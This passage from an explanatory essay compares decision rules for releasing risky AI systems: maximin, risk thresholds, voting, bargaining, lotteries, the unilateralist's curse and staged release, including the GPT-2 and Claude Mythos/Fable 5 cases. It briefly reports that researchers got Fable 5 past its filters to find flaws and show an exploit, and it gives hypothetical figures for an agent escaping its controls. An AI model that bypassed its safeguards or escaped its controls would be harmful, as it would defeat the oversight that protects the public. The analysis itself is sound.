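- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster does not count.

If the hospital's patients accept the 10% chance of a fault, the first condition fails. If they know only that the chance is between 5% and 40%, the condition is arguably met, at least in part. Under the third condition, a loss of 1000 from release may well be unacceptable, but a loss of 10 from constraint is not. Patients therefore have a reason under Gardiner's conditions to reject release, but no reason to prefer halting to constraint. The second condition is also doubtful for patients in pain, who may care a lot about a shorter wait.

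For catastrophic risk from AI, the first and third conditions look easier to meet. The sceptical and concerned forecasters in the 2023 study stayed far apart on the probability, and hardly anyone could accept extinction. The second condition is harder to meet, because a person who expects advanced AI to cure major diseases does not see the gains as minor. The sceptics might also deny that the fourth is met.

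Maximin also gives a company deciding alone no reason to prefer halting or continuing if its rivals would carry on, because extinction is then the worst outcome either way. The argument for precaution is stronger for a halt that every developer observes, although the worst outcomes of a world without advanced AI then count too. The objection that precaution forbids everything therefore fails against Gardiner's version, but that version supports a halt in fewer cases than campaigners might hope.

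### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

An organisation can also decide in advance how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold by the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

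A capability threshold instead specifies something a model can do, such as give usable instructions for making a biological weapon, and requires extra safety measures once a model can do it. Risk also depends on who can use the model, how many of them want to do harm, and how well society can defend itself. In the hospital, the share of critically ill patients whom the triage system misranks in a test is like a capability. The same share is much more dangerous on a ward where nobody rechecks waiting patients for three hours.

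Developers mostly use capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to measure than risks. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now, but want companies to derive the capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose, for example, that 20 groups a year attempt one kind of cyberattack, and a company decides that its model may add at most 0.1 successful attacks a year. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most half a percentage point. Evaluators can run trials to find the level of skill at which a model gives that much help, and that level becomes the capability threshold.

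Unless a company first sets a limit on risk, it could set its cyber and biological thresholds at different levels of risk without noticing. Setting the limit before estimating the risk also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that its estimate is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors judge different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

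The most serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable, because there are few past incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might require the company to notify its board or run more tests.

Later work has mostly pushed for more explicit statements of risk. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of experts in Oxford and warn that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. They propose tiers based on expected harm, stated in numbers where possible. Where numbers would be too uncertain, they would use harm scenarios, and they would fall back on capabilities only where scenarios fail too. Cyberattacks are a good candidate for numbers, since organisations already report incidents and small attacks will probably come before large ones.

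Companies' documents are often vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 4% for how it sets its risk tolerance. The framework mentions "severe harm" without defining it and has no criteria for accepting the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Thresholds can also fail when every release passes but the combined risk is too high. Ziosi and colleagues describe how developers increasingly judge marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to some baseline, which may be a competitor's latest model. Suppose each release adds a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of death and the limit is 2 in 100,000 per release. Twenty releases could all pass and together add 20 in 100,000, or 1 in 5,000.

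### Aviation, nuclear power and the three bands

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would average one such failure about every 333 years. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

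The nuclear figures divide risk into three bands. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper line, and needs no further safety measures if its risk is below the lower one. In between, the risk is tolerable only if the operator makes it "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach grew out of a 1974 British law on health and safety at work.

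To apply the bands to the triage system, suppose that a faulty system adds 1 in 1,000 to each patient's yearly risk of death under full release, and 1 in 20,000 if staff check its rankings. If the chance of a fault is between 5% and 40%, the added risks are:

| Option | At a 5% chance of a fault | At a 40% chance of a fault | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 50,000 | Middle |
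| Release | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | Middle or unacceptable |

Constraint is in the middle band across the whole range of probabilities, so the hospital has to look for ways to reduce the risk further. If it has 50,000 patients, constraint would cause an average of one death a year at the 40% end of the range. A second night nurse who halves the risk for £60,000 a year would cost £120,000 per death prevented at that end, and £960,000 at the 5% end. If the hospital considers £2 million a reasonable price for preventing a death, it should hire the nurse in both cases. The rule gives a clear answer here, although critics of the middle band complain that "grossly disproportionate" is vague and can lead to harmful caution.

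Even with the bands, whether release is unacceptable depends on where in the range the true chance of a fault lies, so the hospital still needs one of the earlier rules. A common solution is to add a safety margin, which in practice means acting on something close to the worst estimate. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for weak testing and failed safeguards, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also want margins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They argue for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now and leaning towards safety where data are limited. They would extend thresholds to harms such as large-scale discrimination, which a test of a model's dangerous abilities would miss.

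It is unclear how much authority the older figures have. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace nuclear risk analysis to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who recommended an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 deaths per person per year because people accept such risks in daily life. Most later regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Engineering alone can't explain how much these limits vary. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

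The comparison with AI is also disputed. An OECD post, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, summarises a discussion at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris, where experts from aviation and nuclear power met AI developers. Some participants pointed out that AI systems keep changing and have too many uses for anyone to estimate their risks the way those industries do. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it. This reply is somewhat persuasive, though a reactor has one purpose and a fixed location.

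### What experts think of thresholds

The largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), comes from the OECD and two research institutes. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In a separate public consultation, 45 people answered six open questions on the OECD's website.

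| Statement, in brief | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
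| Between the two, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should reflect the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts thus supported each of the three bands, but they were neutral (0.02) on having exactly two risk thresholds, which three bands require. They may have been thinking of separate thresholds for deaths and economic damage, an idea they liked (1.22).

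The experts had no clear view on whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay off the market. Their average answer was exactly zero, or neutral. Opinion seems to have been more lukewarm than polarised, since the answers varied less than they would have if half the experts had somewhat agreed and half had somewhat disagreed. Schuett and colleagues attribute the neutrality mainly to the poor state of risk estimation. One participant in the consultation wrote of risk-based thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

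Many of the experts belonged to the OECD's own network, and the survey had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results probably overstate support for them. Participation also fell as the survey went on, and no more than 120 people answered any of the questions about how many thresholds there should be. The consultation was open to everyone, but 45 volunteers with an interest in AI policy aren't a representative sample of the public.

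### The choice of rule

Applying the same four rules to the other parties gives:

| Rule | Developer | Patients | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Minimax regret | Constrain | Constrain | Halt |
| Expected value at 10% | Release | Constrain | Halt |
| Best worst-case expected value, 5% to 40% | Constrain | Constrain | Halt |

Maximin is the only rule under which all the parties agree. The hospital could therefore propose it as a neutral and cautious way to settle the dispute, and would get the halt it wants under every rule. The developer has reason to defend expected value, the only rule that lets it release the system. Patients who want shorter waits have reason to accept any rule in the table except maximin.

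The 2025 survey shows signs of the same pattern outside the example. Experts from the private sector were about neutral (−0.08) on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, while the other experts tended to agree (0.70). Only about a fifth of the experts worked in the private sector, and they may have had technical reasons for their answers, but a rule that ties a company's limits to estimated harm would restrict the company more than anyone else.

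Khlaaf and Myers West follow Starr in arguing that technical experts should calculate the risks and democratic institutions should decide how much risk is acceptable. Choosing between maximin and expected value takes some technical understanding, but it is mostly a decision for democratic institutions, because it requires judging how much a bad outcome should count against a likely good one.

The parties might find it easier to agree on one rule for every system the hospital considers over the next ten years, before they know which systems those will be. The hospital couldn't then choose maximin just to block this system, because the rule would also apply to later systems it may want. Some disagreement would remain, because a developer with many products can make up for one bad decision with several good ones, but those later decisions can't make up for a patient's death to that patient.

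## Combining conflicting verdicts into one decision

When the chance of a fault is 10%, each of the three parties in the hospital example prefers a different option. Adding up their scores requires comparing a developer's points with a patient's, but in a vote each party only has to say which option it prefers.

### Majority votes that go in a circle

The expected values give these rankings:

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
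|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Release | Constrain | Halt |
| Patients | Constrain | Halt | Release |
| Hospital | Halt | Release | Constrain |

Each option is one party's first choice, so a simple vote ends in a tie. Voting on two options at a time produces the cycle mentioned earlier, with every vote going two to one. Release beats constraint because the hospital would rather release the system than pay for staff checks. Constraint beats halting, with only the hospital against it. Halting beats release because patients and the hospital both expect to lose from release. Whatever the parties choose, two of the three would prefer another option. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

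A committee would normally hold only two votes, with the winner of the first going up against the remaining option. The order then decides the outcome:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrain or halt | Constrain | Constrain or release | Release |
| Halt or release | Halt | Halt or constrain | Constrain |
| Release or constrain | Release | Release or halt | Halt |

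The option that enters last always wins, so any party could get its favourite by chairing the meeting.

Voters who foresee this can vote tactically. In the first row, patients know that constraint would then lose to release, their last choice. If they vote for halting in the first round instead, halting wins both votes. A developer in the chair who expected this would use the order in the second row. There, the hospital knows that halting would lose to constraint, its last choice, so it votes for release in the first round, and release then beats constraint. The chair still controls the result but has to anticipate tactical votes.

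The cycle exists only when the chance of a fault is between about 9.1% and 12.2%. Just below that range, patients prefer release to halting, and release beats both alternatives. Above it, up to 75%, the hospital would rather pay for the checks than risk a faulty release, so constraint beats both alternatives. A test that moved the estimate from 10% to 13% would therefore give a clear majority decision, even though the parties would still want three different things.

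The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle if the options can be ordered so that each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite, in either direction. The natural order here is halt, constrain, release. The developer and the patients fit the pattern, but the hospital prefers both halt and release to constrain. No other order works either, because whichever option is in the middle is some party's last choice. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, observes that Condorcet's own example fails Black's condition in the same way. The developer could end the cycle by paying the hospital a little more than 11 of the 20 points that the checks cost. The hospital would then prefer constraint to release, and constraint would win.

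### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the parties just need a better voting method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method avoids such problems in general. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists four conditions, each of which sounds modest:

- The method can handle any coherent individual preferences.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
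- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow also required the result to be an ordering, "never a cycle" in the words of an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. No method meets all of these requirements except in very simple cases, such as a choice between two options.

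Voting on pairs fails because it can produce a cycle. A points system never does, but it violates the last of the four conditions. Suppose each party gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. Halting, constraint and release each get three points. The developer then proposes a fourth option, release with a slower screen, which every party ranks just below ordinary release. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, release gets 6, halting 5, constraint 4 and the slower version 3. Release now wins, although no party has changed its ranking of the original three options.

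The theorem shows that no method of counting rankings is perfect, so the parties gain nothing by looking for one. An imperfect method can still work in some cases, and majority voting works well when the chance of a fault is 13%. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to weighted sums.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing AI systems themselves against such conditions. Under their version of the majority criterion, a system shouldn't select an outcome if most stakeholders prefer another available one. This rules out all three options in the hospital's cycle. Their unanimity condition rules out an option only if everyone prefers another, so it rules out none of them. They propose measuring how often a system breaks such conditions instead of demanding that it never does.

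### Vetoes, defaults and payments

Under a unanimity rule, every party has a veto, and the default applies if they can't agree. If the default is to halt, the hospital blocks both constraint, which would leave it 20 worse off, and release, which would leave it 9 worse off, so the system stays off. If the system is already in full use and release is the default, the developer blocks both alternatives. If constraint is the default, patients block release, and patients and the developer both block halting. Each option is chosen when it is the default, so whoever sets the default determines the outcome.

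When halting is the default, the developer can change this by paying the hospital to accept constraint. The hospital needs at least 20 to cover its loss, and the developer can pay up to 26 before it would be better off with no system. Patients gain 26 from constraint without any payment, so a payment from 20 to 26 makes constraint acceptable to all three parties.

The two sides still have to agree on the payment. Under John Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, they would split the gain of 6 equally, for a payment of 23. In practice, the party that can more easily wait or walk away tends to get more of the gain. If the developer is running out of money and the hospital is content with its present system, the payment will probably be close to 26. If three other hospitals are eager to have the system, it will be closer to 20.

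Release can also pass if the developer compensates the others. To be no worse off than under a halt, patients need at least 10 and the hospital at least 9. The developer expects 70 from release, so it could pay both and keep 51, compared with at most 6 under constraint. Patients might instead demand 36, which would make release as good for them as constraint, and the developer could afford that too.

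If the parties can bargain freely, the default affects who pays more than it affects the decision. With release as the default, patients and the hospital would have to pay the developer 70 to halt, but halting is worth only 19 to them, so release would go ahead under either default. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument about legal rights in 1960. Patients would still prefer halting as the default, because they would then receive at least 10 instead of nothing.

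This assumes that money can compensate the patients for their risk. A payment of 10 in advance covers their average loss, but if the system is faulty, they lose 1000 and have received only 10. Having to pay the full 1000 whenever there was a fault would cost the developer 100 on average. That is more than the 70 it expects from release, so it would go back to offering constraint.

The developer also doesn't need to pay anyone who can't block the deal. If patients had no veto, it could pay the hospital 9 points and release the system, leaving patients 10 points worse off. But more vetoes make agreement harder. Suppose four departments of the hospital each have a veto on constraint and each demand 2 points on top of the hospital's costs. The developer would have to pay 28 points, which is more than the deal is worth to it, so it would refuse even though everyone could have gained from a deal.

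### A mixture that everyone accepts

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* looks for unanimous agreement without payments, by mixing deployments. A company might, for example, send 90% of requests to a powerful but riskier model and 10% to a safer one. Each party compares its minimum standard with the average value of the mixture's parts, weighted by their shares. In the paper's example, three parties consider three options, here called A, B and C:

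| Party | A | B | C | Minimum | 25% A, 60% B, 15% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.32 |

No single option meets all three minimums, because party 2 rejects A, party 3 rejects B, and party 1 rejects C. But the mixture in the last column does. For party 1, for example, its value is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.60 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.64.

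The parties never have to state these numbers. An algorithm proposes mixtures, and they answer only yes or no. Party 3 rejects B and accepts C, so a mixture of the two must need some minimum share of C to be acceptable. The algorithm first tries half C, and party 3 says yes. It then tries a quarter (yes), an eighth (yes) and a sixteenth (no), and keeps halving the gap between the highest share that party 3 rejected and the lowest that it accepted. If all the values and minimums are multiples of 0.1, only certain fractions can be the boundary, and eight questions are enough to identify it as exactly one eighth. With a second search of this kind and a question about each option alone, the algorithm can determine every mixture that party 3 would accept, using at most 19 questions in total.

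To save questions, the algorithm looks for a party's boundary only after that party has rejected a proposal. Each time, it proposes as much of option A as the boundaries it already knows allow. On the example, it works like this:

1. It proposes A alone. Party 1 accepts and party 2 rejects, so it finds party 2's boundary.
2. It proposes 37.5% A and 62.5% B. Party 1 accepts and party 3 rejects, so it finds party 3's boundary.
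3. It proposes about 29.7% A, 57.8% B and 12.5% C. Party 1 accepts, and the search is over.

This takes at most 43 questions, compared with 57 to find all three boundaries, and party 1 never has to reveal its boundary. But the result gives parties 2 and 3 exactly their minimum, while the mixture in the table gives everyone slightly more. The result contains so much A only because A comes first on the list. Someone has to choose that order, and it can affect the outcome, as the order of votes did in the cycle.

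Sometimes no acceptable mixture exists. The algorithm can then prove this and identify a small group of parties whose standards conflict. With three options, this group never needs more than three members, even if a thousand people take part. Suppose the developer in the hospital example insists on gaining at least 2 points and the hospital refuses any loss. Halting gives the developer nothing, and any mixture that includes constraining or releasing the system leaves the hospital with a loss. The proof would identify the developer and the hospital as the parties in conflict, so pressing patients to compromise would be pointless.

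The parties would also know that they have to lower a standard or find a new option. One new option is constraint with a payment of 23, which leaves the developer and the hospital with 3 points each. The proof doesn't show which of the two should concede.

The parties could settle for a mixture of options that satisfies as many of them as possible. The paper proves that finding such a mixture is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case, though three parties could easily work it out. A more practical worry is that few people could say consistently whether they would accept 12.5% of an option but not 12.1%. The algorithm needs exact answers, and the paper leaves inconsistent ones to future research.

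Some people also object to mixing in principle. Someone who thinks digital phrenology is wrong in itself would not approve of using it on 15% of job applicants. In the hospital, two patients with the same chest pain might wait different lengths of time because a computer randomly assigned them to different systems. Some people would call that fair because both had the same chance, but others would call it arbitrary.

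For some dangers, limited use is nearly as bad as full use. Suppose that an AI agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping its controls each time someone uses it, and that full release means 10,000 uses a day. An escape on the first day is almost certain. Cutting use to 15% still leaves a 78% chance of at least one escape that day, because 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78. Averaging also makes little sense for publishing a model's weights. Publishing 15% of them isn't a useful option, and a 15% chance of publishing them all risks something that can't be undone.

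### Reasons to overstate

So far, everyone has answered honestly. But in the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that, under almost every voting method, a voter can sometimes get a better result by giving a false ranking. This is true of any method that always picks a single winner from the rankings, allows any of three or more options to win, and doesn't let one voter always get their way. The patients who voted to halt when they preferred to constrain were doing this.

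People can also gain by misreporting their scores. With honest scores, release beats constraint by 51 to 32 in the hospital example. Suppose the patients' representative says that patients would lose 1200 points from a faulty release, not 1000. Their expected value from release falls from −10 to −30, the total for release falls to 31, and constraint wins by one point. Patients end up 36 points better off than if their representative had told the truth. But if the developer expects this, it will exaggerate its own gains, and the totals will soon reflect very little of anyone's interests. Outsiders can't easily tell an exaggeration from the truth, because some patients really might lose 1200 points.

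People can also lie with yes-or-no answers. In the three-party example, party 3 could answer as if its minimum were 0.38 instead of 0.3. An acceptable mixture would still exist, and it would contain at least 22.5% of party 3's favourite option, up from 12.5% in the algorithm's first result. But if party 3 answered as if its minimum were 0.4, no mixture would be acceptable, and the algorithm would correctly prove that the reported standards were incompatible, even though the real ones were compatible. The paper deliberately leaves strategic answers out of its model.

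Bachmann and colleagues suggest one defence against exaggerated answers, which is to set numerical thresholds at the median. Suppose that five people want to allow at most 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 serious delays a year. The median is 10. If the person who wants 40 says 1,000 instead, the median stays the same, whereas the average jumps from 15.4 to 207.4. This works when everyone prefers thresholds closer to their own ideal. It wouldn't reliably work with a participant like the hospital, which prefers either extreme to the middle.

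Economists have also proposed charging people for the effect of their answers on everyone else. Moving from release to constraint leaves the developer and the hospital a combined 55 points worse off. If patients had to pay 55 whenever their answers caused that move, lying to gain 36 would not be worth it. But patients who truthfully reported a loss big enough to change the result would pay the same amount, and it is hard to imagine a hospital charging patients for reporting their fears.

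### When any one actor can release

A veto works only if it can stop others from acting. If five developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous ability, any of them can publish its weights, and the other four can't undo it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too many releases even if every developer wants only what is best for the world. This happens because their estimates differ and the most optimistic developer decides for everybody, whereas developers in the stag hunt race because they don't trust each other.

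In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each of N actors estimates V with an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose that publishing the weights would be harmful, with V = −1, and that the errors follow a standard normal distribution. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single developer has a 15.9% chance of wrongly publishing. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.841⁵, or about 58%. With ten, it is 82%.

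The mirror case arises when any one actor can block something. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If a release would be good, with V = +1, and five honest reviewers can each stop it, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them will. For five actors, the two rules compare with a majority vote as follows:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a good release does not |
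|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 58% | 0.01% |
| Majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| Any one can block | 0.01% | 58% |

Majority voting produces the fewest errors overall, but giving everyone a veto may still be better if a harmful release is bad enough. If half of all proposed releases are harmful and the chances of error stay the same, vetoes are better when a harmful release does more than about 18 times as much harm as blocking a good one. A ratio that high is plausible for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for a slightly unreliable chatbot.

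These figures depend on the developers' errors being independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together. In that case, having five developers adds less danger than the formula suggests, but a majority vote also gives less protection.

The developers could share their evidence, although some of it may be dangerous to share. They could also correct for the curse without talking to each other, if each assumes that it is probably the most optimistic and demands a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, four actors do best if they act only when their estimate is above 1. With V = −1, this threshold cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 50% to about 9%. A forum post, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that people often overlook this correction and treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents. To make the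 correction, each developer must know roughly how many others could act, which is difficult when some work in secret.

Another approach is for everyone to keep their own opinion but let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of the five decide, cuts the chance of a wrongful release from 58% to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a more realistic precedent. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The halt lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which replaced it with constraints in the form of guidelines for restarting the work.

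*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against this sort of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to the group might not have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones, and that past societies often discouraged independent action too much for other reasons. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows how often a lone actor has been right. Most historical acts of defiance are also a poor guide to publishing a dangerous model, because publication is irreversible.

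Deferring to a vote also means deciding who votes. The actors who could release a system are the easiest to identify, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that this group may lean towards action, since people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. For example, a vote among five AI developers would leave out everyone who decided years ago that such models were too dangerous to build, along with the people a release would affect. But a developer that intends to publish regardless of the result has a weak claim to take part, because it would help bind the others without accepting any limit itself.

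## Staged release, stopping conditions and review

A developer that starts with a limited release can decide again after seeing the system in use, whereas a vote or a bargain settles the matter once. Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, introduced the idea into environmental economics in 1974, for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The OECD calls it "quasi-option value" and says it depends on uncertainty, an action that can't be undone, and a chance to learn more.

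### Deciding twice

Suppose the triage system has a 20% chance of a fault and will run for two periods, with the same payoffs in each. Using it in the first period, even with staff checks, will reveal by the end of that period whether it is faulty. In a single period, the developer expects 40 from release and 22 from constraint, so it would release the system.

Over two periods, a release that can't be undone yields 40 + 40 = 80. If the developer constrains the system first, it gets 22, then releases a sound system for 100 or halts a faulty one for 0, which makes 22 + 0.8 × 100 = 102. A release that it can withdraw yields 40 + 80 = 120. The same sums for the other parties give:

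| Plan | Developer | Patients | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release for good | 80 | −240 | −116 |
| Constrain first, then decide | 102 | 102 | 12 |
| Release, withdraw if faulty | 120 | −40 | −26 |

Constraining first is the only one of these plans that all three parties prefer to having no system. The hospital never chose constraint when there was only one decision, but it gains from this plan because it loses 20 during the period of checks and then has an 80% chance of gaining 40. The developer would still rather release the system first and withdraw it if necessary, but withdrawal doesn't undo the harm a faulty system does to patients in the first period.

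A developer that ignored what it would learn would value constraining first at only 22 + 40 = 62, and would choose the permanent release at 80. The 40 points it left out are the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a correction for the common habit of replacing uncertain quantities with their averages. An irreversible decision can still be better with this value included. At a 10% chance of a fault, the permanent release is worth 140 to the developer and constraining first only 116. The two plans are worth the same at about 15%.

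The result depends mainly on whether limited use reveals the fault. If it does so with probability d, and the developer releases the system whenever nobody has found a fault, constraining first is worth 62 + 40d to the developer. This is better for the developer than the permanent release if d is above 45%. The hospital gains from the plan only if d is above about 87%. A trial that runs only by day could easily fall short, since the fault may appear only at night.

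The other assumptions are that the developer loses nothing by waiting or by withdrawing the system. If a rival took more than 27.5 of the 100 points that a sound system would earn in the second period, the developer would do better to release the system permanently at the start. If the developer lost more than 90 points by withdrawing a fully released system, constraining it first would be better than releasing it with the option to withdraw. The system also has to stay the same, because a trial of one version may provide little evidence about the next.

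Fisher and Hanemann distinguish cases where people can learn only by going ahead from cases where they can learn without doing so. An oil company may have to drill to find out how much oil there is, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting it down. The case for some use is stronger when only use can reveal the answer. If the chance of a fault is 80%, a developer with only one period would halt, because constraint is worth −2. With two periods, constraint is worth −2 + 0.2 × 100 = 18. But if testing the system on old cases can reveal the fault, there is no need to try it on patients. Even the size of a necessary trial should depend on how quickly the information arrives. If 200 patients would show nearly as much as 20,000, there is little reason to expose the rest.

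### What can be withdrawn

Published weights correspond to the permanent release. Access through the developer's servers is closer to the release that can be withdrawn, although the developer can't take back an attack plan that a user has saved. Users can also train a rival model on a system's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic tries to detect this on its newest models.

Restricting access to a chosen group limits the damage, but the choice of group affects what the developer can learn. People the developer picks because they are trustworthy will probably use the system responsibly, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it.

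A hospital can first have the system rank patients while nurses sort them as usual without seeing the rankings, so its mistakes harm nobody. Comparing the two shows how often they disagree, but not whether tired nurses would follow a bad ranking. To find that out, the hospital has to show nurses the rankings, which is the constrained option.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release widely known with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, the company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It published only a small version at first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave time to analyse risks and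 benefits as the models grew.

OpenAI published the weights each time, so it couldn't undo any stage, but the early stages released only weaker models. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that before the last stage, OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions already available. This was reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI couldn't watch what people did with downloaded copies, and spammers who had no use for a weak model might still use a stronger one.

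OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. In August, two graduate students at Brown University had done so without any background in language modelling. Once others could release an equivalent, holding the model back protected the public less. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after larger models appeared, to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

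### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without releasing it to the public. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software, so they could repair their code before attackers had a similar tool.

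Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they classed as high or critical severity. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91% were real and that 62% were high or critical.

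Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and 75 had been patched. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Many of the reports were recent, so the number of patches was bound to rise, but a head start of a few weeks seems to have been too short for much of this software.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose organisations whose code an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each also had to meet security requirements. Such lists do not always keep other people out. A few unauthorised users reportedly reached the model on the day of the announcement,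 according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had made wider access depend on building sufficient safeguards. In its 2 June announcement, the company said that it did not yet have them and knew of no other developer that did. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5, but with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic now called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

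Both statements could be true if the last tests finished that week. But neither announcement gives a level the safeguards had to reach, so a reader can't tell what had changed. As evidence, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards one in a brief test. The 200 or so partners could not have supplied this evidence, because they were using the model to defend their own systems, not trying to misuse it.

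By late November, the newest version with fewer safeguards was still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Stopping conditions

Three days after the public release, the US government issued the order that led Anthropic to take both models offline. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. The government may have had reasons it didn't share, but the two sides had not agreed beforehand what sort of finding would justify a stop.

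A usable stopping condition needs a measure, a level, someone to check it, someone who can stop the system, and a rule for restarting. The hospital might write:

| Part | The hospital's rule | What the parties may disagree about |
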